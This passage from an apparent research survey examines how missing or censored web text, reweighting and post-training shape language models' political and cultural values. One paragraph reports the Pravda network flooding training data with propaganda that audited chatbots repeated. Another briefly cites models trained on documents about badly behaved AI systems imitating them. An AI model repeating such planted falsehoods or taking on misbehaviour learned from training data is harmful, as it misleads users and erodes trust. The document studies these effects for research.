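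The last study covered 37 countries that each have one dominant language. Models gave answers more favorable to the government in the local language than in English where the media were less free, but the language made little difference where the media were free. This result is a correlation, and it could have causes other than state media. People in some of these countries may sincerely approve of their governments and say so online, and post-training could differ between languages. The Llama experiment makes state media a more plausible explanation, because it shows that such text can produce the same pattern.

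Approval of a government is only one kind of value, and none of the six studies covered family or religious values. State media may have less influence on those values, since governments usually publish more about their own achievements than about family matters such as inheritance.

### Censorship as a cause of missing data

A government can also shape a corpus by punishing dissent. Suppose 60 percent of a country supports a war and 40 percent opposes it. If 5 percent of supporters post about the war, but only 0.5 percent of opponents do because they fear prison, about 94 percent of the posts will support it. The opposing views are missing not at random, meaning that people's views affect whether they post. Giving more weight to young people or city dwellers would therefore not correct the figure if opponents in every group are equally afraid. Some people may also post support they don't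 feel, which makes even the recorded views unreliable.

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, dealt with this problem by deleting text. It trained TildeOpen, an open 30-billion-parameter model, to work well in 34 European languages, including small ones such as Latvian and Estonian. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps for removing Russian propaganda. Tilde first blocked websites that the European Union or national regulators had banned, which it regards as a legal obligation. It then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics by computer and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. The second step removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

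Their argument for the second step resembles the statistical one. Most Russian web text comes from Russia, where publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison and the law restricts favorable statements about LGBT people. They argue that the text is one-sided on these subjects because other views are suppressed, not because society agrees. A developer who kept the text would be treating the views people may legally publish as the views they hold.

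Some publishers seem to write for language models on purpose. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to attract human readers. In an audit that Bergmanis and colleagues cite, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. A list of banned addresses could miss copies of these articles on other websites, which is a reason to filter by topic as well.

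The main objection to a topic filter is that it removes text regardless of the view expressed. It deletes a Russian exile's essay against the war along with the official speech the essay attacks, and a gay man's forum post along with the insults below it. If censorship had already made such writing rare, the filter may remove most of what was left. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

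If developers delete Russian text about war and homosexuality, the model will still learn about these subjects from Polish, German and English text, and may carry what it learns into its Russian answers. That could be an improvement, but it replaces one set of views with another. Gururangan and colleagues argue that any choice of which text is good enough for a corpus implies a value judgment, and Tilde is unusually open about its own. Besides the statistical argument, it cites the risk of hate speech and of text that justifies invading another country, and notes that EU law protects people from discrimination based on sexual orientation.

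Choosing which languages to filter is also a judgment. Bergmanis and colleagues say that a range of views on these subjects can appear in the other languages of their corpus. But TildeOpen also covers Serbian and Turkish. In FineWeb-2, one of the corpora Tilde used, state media, most of it controlled, makes up 7.0 percent of Serbian pages in Latin script and 3.4 percent of Turkish pages, compared with 1.0 percent of Russian pages. Controlling broadcasters is different from imprisoning people for dissent, so the comparison doesn't prove that Tilde should have filtered Serbian and Turkish too. It does suggest that a developer who wants to correct for censorship needs a rule that applies to every country.

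Keeping the Russian text would also have been a choice, because it would have favored the people whom the law allows to speak. A less drastic filter could have removed documents based on their arguments instead of their topics, though Tilde would then have had to decide which arguments to remove. The company could measure the effect by training two smaller models, one with the deleted topics and one without, and asking both in Russian about the war and LGBT rights. Tilde has not yet tested TildeOpen for political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for most of the model's languages.

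## How corpus shares turn into model values

A change in the share of training text that favors a view does not necessarily change a model's answers by the same amount. A model can learn a minority's view during pretraining but almost never express it, and post-training affects which learned views appear in its answers when someone asks for advice.

### Default answers and answers on request

After a neutral prompt in the earlier two-group example, an accurate model would assign a 43 percent chance to the norm that grown children owe their parents a home. If the writer clearly came from group B, the chance would be 90 percent.

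B's absence can therefore do two kinds of damage. A lower share of pages is enough to shift the model's default answer, which it gives when it has no information about the user, toward the majority's view. If the pages from B are so few or so untypical that the model can't learn what B's members think, it also can't state B's view when someone asks for it. A woman from B who dislikes the default answer can say where she comes from and ask again, but this won't help if the model never learned her community's view.

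A model's default answers can be more lopsided than the probabilities behind them, depending on how it picks its words. A chatbot that assigns a 43 percent probability to endorsing the norm and 57 percent to rejecting it will reject it every time if it always gives the most probable answer.

A similar gap appears when a model answers on behalf of a particular group. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of each of 66 countries and regions. They also asked the models to estimate what percentage of people there would choose each option. On 37 percent of questions, the answer a model was most likely to give differed from the one it estimated to be most popular. The estimates matched the real distributions better than the probabilities the models assigned to each option when answering, scoring 0.84 to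 0.88 compared with 0.77 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Those probabilities were too concentrated on one or two options, so a model can describe a divided public fairly well and still answer as if its members agreed.

A good score doesn't prove that a model has learned about a group. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match among the 66 countries for OLMo-3.1-32B's percentages, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that spreads its guesses evenly will appear to match them.

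Naming a group in the prompt doesn't reliably make a model express that group's views, as the earlier comparisons of countries showed. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer, and found that most matched groups' opinions better when the prompt did not mention the group. Missing text, stereotypes in the existing text, and post-training could each contribute to such failures.

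### Political text and political answers

Researchers need models with public training data to link the contents of a corpus to a model's positions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three such models whose training data do not overlap. It samples documents from four pretraining corpora and two post-training datasets, and uses other language models to label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

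Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining corpora, and 4.5 to 6.3 times as common in the post-training datasets. Only about 5 percent of pretraining documents and 2.5 percent of post-training documents leaned left or right. These ratios may be too low, because the labeling method missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

The researchers then scored each dataset on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the score is

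stance = (S − O)/(S + O),

so 80 supporting and 20 opposing documents give 0.6. They scored the models on the same issues with 239 statements from voting advice tools in seven European countries, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement. Across the eight issues, the scores of models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3 the correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training, which suggests that pretraining had set most of the pattern. Pythia's was 0.66, and with so few issues it was not statistically significant.

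These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The pretraining corpora are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are, so it would be perfect even if a model's stance on every issue were exactly half or twice as strong as its corpus's. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause. They also didn't compare the documents with the opinions of any population, so the surplus of left-leaning text doesn't show who is missing.

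Experiments that add text to pretraining give better evidence of causation. The experiment with Chinese state media gave such evidence for political views. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Tice and colleagues added documents that portrayed AI systems as well or badly behaved. The resulting models behaved like the AI systems in the documents, and the effect lasted through post-training.

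### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. If the original model leans toward certain values, the reward model may keep that lean and pass it on to the chatbots it helps train.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compares the values of ten leading reward models, each based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers used 54 wordings of a prompt asking for the greatest or worst thing ever in one word, and compared how the models scored possible answers. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had used the same preference data to train a model on each base.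 The Gemma-based model's top answer was a form of "Love", and the Llama-based model's was a form of "Freedom".

The difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models is one of degree. Both had more words about relationships than about achievement and independence among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The averages were 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models, and 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

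The researchers found the same split in the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama. They then trained new reward models from both, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models based on a third family, Qwen, differed from the others. A Gemma and Llama pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, perhaps because their method deliberately preserved part of the original model.

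Human ratings therefore don't fully replace what a model learned earlier. But Google and Meta have not published the pretraining corpora, so outsiders can't tell which text, present or missing, led one model family to favor love and the other freedom. The companies' training methods may also differ in ways that affect these values.

### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

To measure how far a given imbalance skews a model, researchers have to control the imbalance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with post-training data in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They chose OpinionQA questions on which two American groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats versus Republicans, college graduates versus people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants versus everyone else.

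The researchers used half of the questions, which they call covered questions, for training, each in 25 wordings. They held out the other half, the uncovered questions, to test whether a lean would spread to subjects not covered in training. For each pair of groups, they made eleven datasets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) using combinations of three methods:

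- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives it a preferred and a rejected answer, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has it write several answers to a question, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable.

All five training paths began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both, in either order. In the main experiment, only the last stage used an unbalanced mixture.

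Liu and colleagues measured the result with two scores. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of questions on which the model gives the most common answer of group 1 and of group 2. Then

agreement = n₁/(n₁ + n₂).

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. Answers that match neither group do not count. If p is group 1's share of the training examples, then

amplification = agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5.

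A positive amplification score means that the model's answers are more lopsided than its data. For example, after supervised fine-tuning on examples that were 60 percent Democratic, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72, an amplification of 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 points. With 40 percent Democratic examples, its agreement was 0.26, an amplification of 14 points in the other direction. The effect was much stronger when college graduates supplied 70 percent of the examples in a DPO stage. Agreement with them reached 0.97, so the answers barely reflected the other group's 30 percent.

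This table shows amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor completely one-sided.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
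| Supervised, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Every path amplified the imbalance on covered questions. Only one of the 45 combinations of path, model and group pair had an average below zero. Amplification persisted when the researchers changed the random seed or the prompt, and when they mixed in general training data.

Part of the amplification comes from counting only the most probable answer. A model that had learned a 60–40 split exactly on every question would choose the 60 percent answer each time and score 1.0. When Liu and colleagues compared full probability distributions instead, amplification fell on every path but stayed positive on average. Users mostly see answers, not probabilities, so the larger figures from counting top answers may be closer to what they experience.

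On questions the training data did not cover, the models still moved toward the better-represented group, mainly as its share rose from 30 to 70 percent. Beyond that the effect leveled off. The negative scores in the table mean that the answers were less lopsided than the data, not that they favored the smaller group. The lean was stronger for party and religion, where answers averaged about 20 points from parity, than for education, where they averaged about 11. One possible reason is that opinions within a party or a faith tend to be correlated, so learning some of them helps a model guess the rest. If so, losing text from a community with a distinctive outlook could affect answers on subjects its members never wrote about.

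In a repeat of the experiment, models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. Agreement then rose roughly in line with the mixture, so reasoning removed most of the amplification but left the original imbalance. Many current models reason before answering, so they may amplify less than the table suggests. But GPT-5.4 wrote the sample reasoning for the supervised and DPO stages, and different samples might have had a different effect.

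### Removing a lean and passing it on

A developer who discovers a lean might retrain the model on balanced data, but whether this works depends on the method. Liu and colleagues started with eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all of them to parity when 40 to 60 percent of the examples were Democratic. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach parity.

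Paths with both DPO and GRPO sometimes failed to reach parity whatever the mixture. When GRPO came last, this happened with four of the eleven Llama models, five of the eleven Qwen models and eight of the eleven OLMo models. The same path had amplified lean the least in the main experiment, so a method that adds little lean can evidently still be poor at removing existing lean.

A corrected model may also keep traces of its original lean. One experiment halved the change made by the final training stage in Llama models whose party preference had been reversed by later training. About half of the answers that matched the new preference flipped back. In models that had favored the same party throughout, almost none changed. An agreement score alone would not reveal this difference.

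Leans can also spread between models. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions each from tests of grammar and common sense, general knowledge, and school mathematics, then trained three smaller models on the answers. None of the questions asked for opinions. Yet smaller models trained on answers from a model that favored one group always agreed with that group more than those trained on answers from its counterpart. A gap in one company's data could therefore affect models from developers who never used that data.

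### Values that enter during post-training

Most post-training data is meant to teach a model to be helpful, but it can also give the model political views. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

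Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. On immigration, one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 points after fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and most of the rise came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, made the same model more supportive. The results differed because about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its answers and tended to avoid taking sides. If they are right, the Llama model's neutrality came from an older model's post-training rather than from the public.

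Further training on standard preference data usually changed these positions little, because the preferred and rejected answers differed more in style than in stance. There were exceptions, including one method that raised the probability of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, preference training could shift values considerably, especially in a direction the model already favored. The study did not examine pretraining, so it doesn't contradict the finding that reward models inherit leanings from it.

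Post-training also seems to make models' answers kinder than those of the people they are supposed to represent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared 18 models with survey respondents on 406 questions. The models leaned slightly but consistently toward the gentler or more socially approved answer, most clearly on questions about avoiding harm and presenting oneself well. To find the source, they compared five sizes of Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. The lean grew in four sizes and shrank slightly in the other.

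They then told three models to play people who were selfish and tolerant of harm. On questions about helping others, avoiding harm and seeking approval, the models still answered at least as kindly as the average person. The models failed to express the views requested, but missing text is an unlikely cause, because the web has plenty of selfish and cruel writing. A model might similarly soften a community's stern views on punishment even if it had been trained on plenty of that community's text.

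Some of the lost range can be recovered. Li and colleagues asked each question twice, once with a description of the person and once without, and divided the first set of probabilities by a power of the second:

corrected probability ∝ P(answer | person)/P(answer | no description)^α.

Suppose a model gives the kind answer a probability of 80 percent when given a description of a particular person and 90 percent without one. With α = 0.5, the corrected probability is about 57 percent. At roughly this strength, the average lean of one Qwen model nearly disappeared in all six categories of question. The description had evidently affected the model's probabilities even where its answers hardly showed it. The method cannot recover a view that the model never learned.

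### Raters as a second sample

The people who rate a model's answers are also a sample of the population, and that sample has its own nonresponse problem. It leaves out anyone who doesn't find the work, doesn't qualify for it or doesn't think the pay is worth it. This gap is separate from the one among web authors, although many people, such as those without an internet connection, are probably missing from both samples.

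Recruitment rules exclude other people. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected judgments on how AI assistants should handle private information, which communities may well disagree about. Its 599 raters lived in more than 20 countries, but all needed a university degree, fluent English, at least 200 completed tasks on the recruitment platform Prolific and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. Such rules help researchers get careful work, but they gave people without degrees no chance of taking part, so positivity fails and no weighting of the ratings can represent them.

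Researchers sometimes can't recruit enough people from a group even when they try. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tried to balance the education levels of its Prolific participants in several languages, but found too few Chinese participants to do it at scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recruited more widely, with 3,603 raters in five countries, but projects like this still depend on whom a labeling company can hire. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists who supplies the preference data as an open question.

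*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) reports that an unrepresentative pool of raters can make models that detect offensive language worse at predicting people's judgments. Combining ratings can increase the bias. If raters came from groups A and B in the same proportions as the web authors in the two-group example, 43 percent would endorse the norm. A developer who asked three of them and kept the majority answer would record an endorsement only about 40 percent of the time. With larger panels, that figure would fall toward zero.

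Developers also discard some of the ratings they collect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have no settled opinion on the questions they answer. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing these raters could improve the data if they were careless, but it could exclude a community's views if they were inconsistent because the questions were unfamiliar or badly translated.

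Companies can learn from users' behavior instead of hiring raters, for instance by treating a copied answer as a good one. But *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people often copy useful facts and rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, so not copying an answer doesn't mean they disliked it. People who don't use the chatbot provide none of this data.

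### How much missing web text explains

No study has separated the effect of missing web text on a model's values from the effects of everything else. For default answers on contested public issues, post-training probably matters more. It moved one model's stance on immigration by 38 points. The opt-outs that Fan and colleagues applied removed 8 percent of a corpus, which would shift an average view by less than two points, assuming a plausible difference in opinion between the removed and remaining text.

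Missing text probably matters more for questions that post-training never covers, such as who should inherit a fishing boat. On these questions, a model has to rely on its pretraining or on a leaning carried over from other subjects. Missing text should matter most when someone asks what a small community thinks, because post-training is unlikely to supply that knowledge if the web did not.

The two stages can also compound each other's imbalances. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a group with 40 percent of the examples got only 26 percent of the matching answers. If the people who write post-training examples come from the same groups that dominate the web, a modest absence from the data could become a large one in the finished model. But a developer could also use post-training to offset the web's imbalance.

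All these inferences go beyond what the experiments tested. Liu and colleagues varied the shares of two opinions and kept everything else the same. Both groups' answers were in English, addressed the same questions and came from large populations that write a lot online. When a real community is missing, its language, choice of subjects and reasons are missing too, and outsiders' descriptions may take their place. The models trained only on Republican answers never gave the Democrats' usual answer to a covered question, but their pretraining still contained millions of pages by Democrats.

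The experiment would be more informative about absent groups if researchers also asked those models to predict what most Democrats would say. If the predictions were still accurate, one-sided post-training would have changed the models' default answers without erasing their knowledge of Democrats' views, and a user could get those views by asking for them.

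## Reweighting the text that exists

A developer who finds that a group supplies too little text can give more weight to the text that group has already written. Reweighting requires no new data, and survey statisticians have long used it to correct for nonresponse. It works well when a group's published pages resemble what its silent members would have written, but can mislead otherwise.

### How surveys weight answers

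In inverse-probability weighting, the weight of each answer is 1 divided by the person's response propensity. If 4 percent of group A and 1 percent of group B publish, as in the earlier two-group example, each page from A stands for 25 people and each page from B for 100. The weighted average is

Σwy / Σw,

where w is a page's weight and y is 1 if the page endorses the norm and 0 if it doesn't. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 1 and 4 give the same result as 25 and 100.

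Researchers usually have to estimate the propensities, which they can do if they know something about the people who didn't answer. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used a list of every researcher invited to its survey, with each person's field, publications, citations, academic age and earlier involvement with AI. The survey team predicted each person's chance of responding from these traits and weighted the answers accordingly, which barely changed the results. The small change is reassuring only if no other trait affected both whether people responded and what they said.

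Post-stratification needs only each group's share of the population. Researchers divide that share by the group's share of the data to get a weight for its pages. Suppose B makes up 20 percent of the population, and a corpus has 80 pages from A and 5 from B. B supplies 5.9 percent of the pages, so each gets a weight of 3.4. A's pages get 0.85, and the ratio is again four to one.

Raking helps when researchers know the population's makeup on several traits separately but not in combination. Suppose a population is split evenly between two languages, and half of it is under 40. A corpus has 50 pages by young speakers of the first language, 20 by its older speakers, 20 by young speakers of the second language and 10 by its older speakers. Weighting for language gives each language 50 percent but leaves young authors with 69 percent of the total weight. Weighting for age corrects that but moves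 the first language to 48.9 percent. Raking alternates between the two steps until both shares settle.

All three methods assume that views are missing at random once the chosen traits are known. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a rare case in which researchers could check a weighted estimate against the true value. The researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Testing only the problems a model had solved correctly overstated the rate of faithful reasoning by about seven percentage points. Weighting by the number of steps in each problem removed between 23 and 34 percent of that error, depending on how the researchers estimated the propensities.

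### What weighting recovers in the two-group example

True support for the norm in the two-group example is 50 percent, because 40 percent of A and 90 percent of B endorse it. Now suppose that only 75 percent of B's pages endorse it, because B's members who endorse the norm publish at a third of the rate of those who reject it. With 80 pages from A and 5 from B, the estimates are

- unweighted: (80 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.75) / 85 = 42 percent
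- with B's pages weighted by four: (80 × 0.40 + 4 × 5 × 0.75) / 100 = 47 percent

Weighting removes five of the eight points of error. The other three remain because B's pages aren't representative of B. Weights of 4.8 for B's endorsing pages and 1.6 for its rejecting pages would give exactly 50 percent, but calculating those weights requires already knowing what B thinks.

As in the earlier storyteller example, extra weight doesn't change the mix of views within a group's own pages. A model trained on the weighted corpus might give a better default answer, but it would still understate support for the norm when a user says she comes from B.

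Unequal weights also make an estimate less precise. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

For 80 pages of weight 1 and 5 pages of weight 4, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 160, so the effective sample size is 100²/160 = 62.5. The weighted average is about as precise as one from 62.5 equally weighted pages. B's fifth of the result depends on only five pages, so if one of them rejected the norm instead of endorsing it, the estimate would fall by four points.

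Kish's effective sample size accounts only for chance variation, while Meng's also accounts for bias. A corpus with the same mix and a million times as many pages would have a Kish effective sample size of 62.5 million, but its weighted estimate would still be 47 percent.

### Sampling some languages more often

In pretraining, developers most often reweight by language, because software can identify the language of most pages. A common rule draws text from each language with probability

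p ∝ n^α,

where n is the amount of text in the language and α is usually between 0 and 1. An α of 1 keeps the natural shares, and an α of 0 gives every language the same share.

If a corpus is 99 percent one language and 1 percent another, and α = 0.3, the small language's share becomes 0.251/(0.997 + 0.251), or about 20 percent, since 0.99^0.3 is 0.997 and 0.01^0.3 is 0.251. Training then uses each document in the small language about 25 times as often as each document in the large one. This table shows the effect of other values of α. It also lists the models that used them, according to *mT5* (2020), which introduced a Google model covering 101 languages.

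| α | Share of the small language | Use of each of its documents, relative to the large language | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | |
| 0.7 | 4% | 4 | mBERT |
| 0.3 | 20% | 25 | XLM-R, mT5 |
| 0.2 | 29% | 39 | MMNMT |
| 0 | 50% | 99 | |

mT5's developers tried 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 and chose 0.3 as a compromise between large and small languages. Researchers still use that exponent. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), it gives English 19.4 percent of the training text when a model covers 12 languages and 5.7 percent when it covers 200.

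Unlike survey weighting, the rule does not take into account how many people speak a language. Icelandic has about ten times as much text in Common Crawl as Assamese. With α = 0.3, a model would get about twice as much Icelandic as Assamese, although Assamese has nearly 70 times as many speakers. A developer who wanted to represent people would have to base the shares on speaker numbers and repeat the few Assamese pages far more often.

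*UniMax* (2023) proposes capping how many times training repeats each language's text and dividing the rest of the training budget evenly among the larger languages. In tests with English and Yoruba, this method narrowed the gap in how well a model predicted the two languages without overfitting (memorizing the training text and getting worse at predicting new text).

Tilde was more cautious with TildeOpen: Bergmanis and colleagues repeated text in small languages at most about 2.5 times. This raised Latvian from 9.8 billion to 22.9 billion tokens, still only 1.1 percent of the total. They also sampled languages more evenly in the first 7.5 percent and the last 25 percent of training. Human reviewers found up to ten times fewer errors in the model's writing than in Gemma 2's for some smaller languages. This is good evidence of better grammar, but nobody compared the model's values with those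 of Latvians.

Large languages can lose from this redistribution, so some developers decline to do it. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reports tests of both the exponent rule and UniMax. Performance improved somewhat in small and medium-sized languages but got clearly worse in large ones. The developers cared more about the large languages, so they kept the natural shares.

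### Weighted losses and the worst-served group

Developers can also keep the sampling the same and change how much each text affects the model. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. Multiplying a document's loss by four makes the document affect the model about as much as four copies would.

*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) isolates the effect of such weights in pretraining. The researchers trained models on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, and changed only the weights on the losses. Compared with equal weights, a rule that adjusted the weights during training raised scores by 12 points on a test of school mathematics and by 0.8 points on a test of general knowledge. Weights can therefore matter a great deal, at least for skills.

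Someone still has to choose the weights. Developers often test several mixtures on small models and use the best one for a large model, as *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) explains. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) sets them by a principle instead. *CTC-DRO* (2025), which applies it to languages in speech recognition, contrasts it with ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the group that currently has the highest one:

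minimize over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's internal numbers and L_g is the average loss on group g's text. In practice, the weight of a group rises while its loss is high and falls as the model improves on it.

Some text is hard for any model to predict, so a high loss doesn't always mean that a group has too little weight. *DoReMi* (2023) therefore compares a model's loss on each kind of text with a reference model's loss on the same text. It finds weights with a 280-million-parameter model, then uses them to train one with 8 billion parameters. *XDoGE* (2025) learns weights for languages. A 2-billion-parameter model trained further with these weights predicted every target language at least as well as it did when trained with equal or natural shares. Neither method is designed to match any population's views.

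Unusual documents can distort the worst-case approach. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and that one remedy is to discard a fraction of the examples with the highest losses. For a small language, those examples could be garbled pages or the most distinctive local writing, and loss alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

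The choice of groups also matters. *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by what they mention, such as gender or religion. A sentence about Muslims would belong to the religion group whether a Muslim or a hostile outsider wrote it. In post-training, *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) divides raters into groups with different preferences and trains the model to please the least satisfied group. This protects minorities among the raters, but not people who never rated an answer.

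### When weights erase a difference

Another widely used method has the same name but a different goal. It gives each example the weight

w = P(group) × P(view) / P(group and view),

which removes any statistical link between group and view from the weighted data. In the two-group example, B's endorsing pages would get a weight of 0.56 and its rejecting pages a weight of 2.3. Only 42 percent of B's weighted text would then endorse the norm, the same share as in A's. The method is meant for cases in which a difference between groups reflects discrimination, but here it would delete B's actual opinion.

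Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested the method on 3,000 simulated datasets of the kind a hospital might use to predict an illness. The harm was greatest when a minority group had the illness more often than the majority. The weighted model missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of that group. The gap between the groups' miss rates shrank, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that number would not have noticed the harm. The simulations used yes-or-no predictions, but it makes sense to measure each group's result, and not just the gap between groups, when studying values too.

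### Groups without text and authors without labels

Reweighting can't help a group that has published nothing. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) give the general formula for a weight as q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is how often a kind of text occurs in the data and q(x) is how often it would occur in the target population. If p(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined. The requirement that p(x) be above zero wherever q(x) is above zero is called the positivity condition. It also applies to sampling rules and group DRO, because a group without text has nothing to sample and no loss to reduce.

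A group with very little text poses nearly the same problem. If B had one page instead of five, that page would need a weight of 20. Kish's effective sample size would fall to about 21, and the estimated share of B that endorses the norm would be either 0% or 100%. Capping the weight would make the overall estimate steadier but bring back part of the original bias.

Developers also need to know who wrote each page, but web crawls don't consistently include this information. Lucy and colleagues recovered some of it from the "about" pages they had collected. They linked 63 percent of the sites to a country, compared with 10 percent using only country-specific web addresses such as those ending in .uk. They estimate that 91 percent of the labels are right. They didn't try to label race or gender, which fewer authors mention and software could easily get wrong. About three-quarters of the sites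 belonged to organizations, which have no age or religion to weight by. Websites without an "about" page got no labels.

Even a small error rate can undo the correction for a small group. Suppose software labels all five of B's pages correctly but mistakes 5 percent of A's pages for B's. Nine pages are now labeled as B's, including four from A, and about 59 percent of the nine endorse the norm. Post-stratification with these labels estimates support in the whole population at 44 percent instead of 47. The labels for African American Language that Deas and colleagues checked were far less accurate, so giving extra weight to text with those labels would also have strengthened imitations and stereotypes.

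### How often text can repeat

Sampling a small language more often usually means training on the same pages again. In the 99-to-1 example with α = 0.3, a training run as long as the whole corpus would use each small-language document about 20 times and each large-language document 0.8 times on average. The benefit depends on how much the model still learns from the repeated passes.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by training small models on the same web text up to 16 times and comparing them with models trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in short training runs and after about ten in the longest runs. Spreading the repeats out over training worked better than repeating one batch several times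 in a row.

Scarce text tolerates more repetition when plenty of other text surrounds it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, carried out more than 2,000 training runs, many of which mixed a limited amount of German, French or Swahili with unlimited English. The best results came with up to 15 to 20 repetitions, apparently because the fresh English text kept the models from memorizing the rest. They describe the declining value of repetition with the formula

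effective text = unique text × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))],

where r is the number of passes and r₁ is a number estimated from the runs. If r₁ were 10, for example, 20 passes would be worth about 9.5 times the unique text, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11 times.

By this standard, the 20 passes in the 99-to-1 example are at the upper end of what works. Leading models might overfit after fewer passes, because larger models overfit sooner and the largest in this study had 805 million parameters. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, overfit more on repeated text. But longer training raises the limit, and adding unrepeated text on similar subjects may raise it further.

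Low-quality text also limits how much repetition helps. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 to 400 languages, keeping English at 40 percent of the text. When the other languages kept their natural shares, adding more hardly affected how well the models predicted the languages already included. When the researchers boosted small languages with an α of about 0.3, predictions got slightly worse as they added languages. They attribute this to noisy pages in the smallest languages, and recommend focusing on collecting and cleaning text instead of balancing it.

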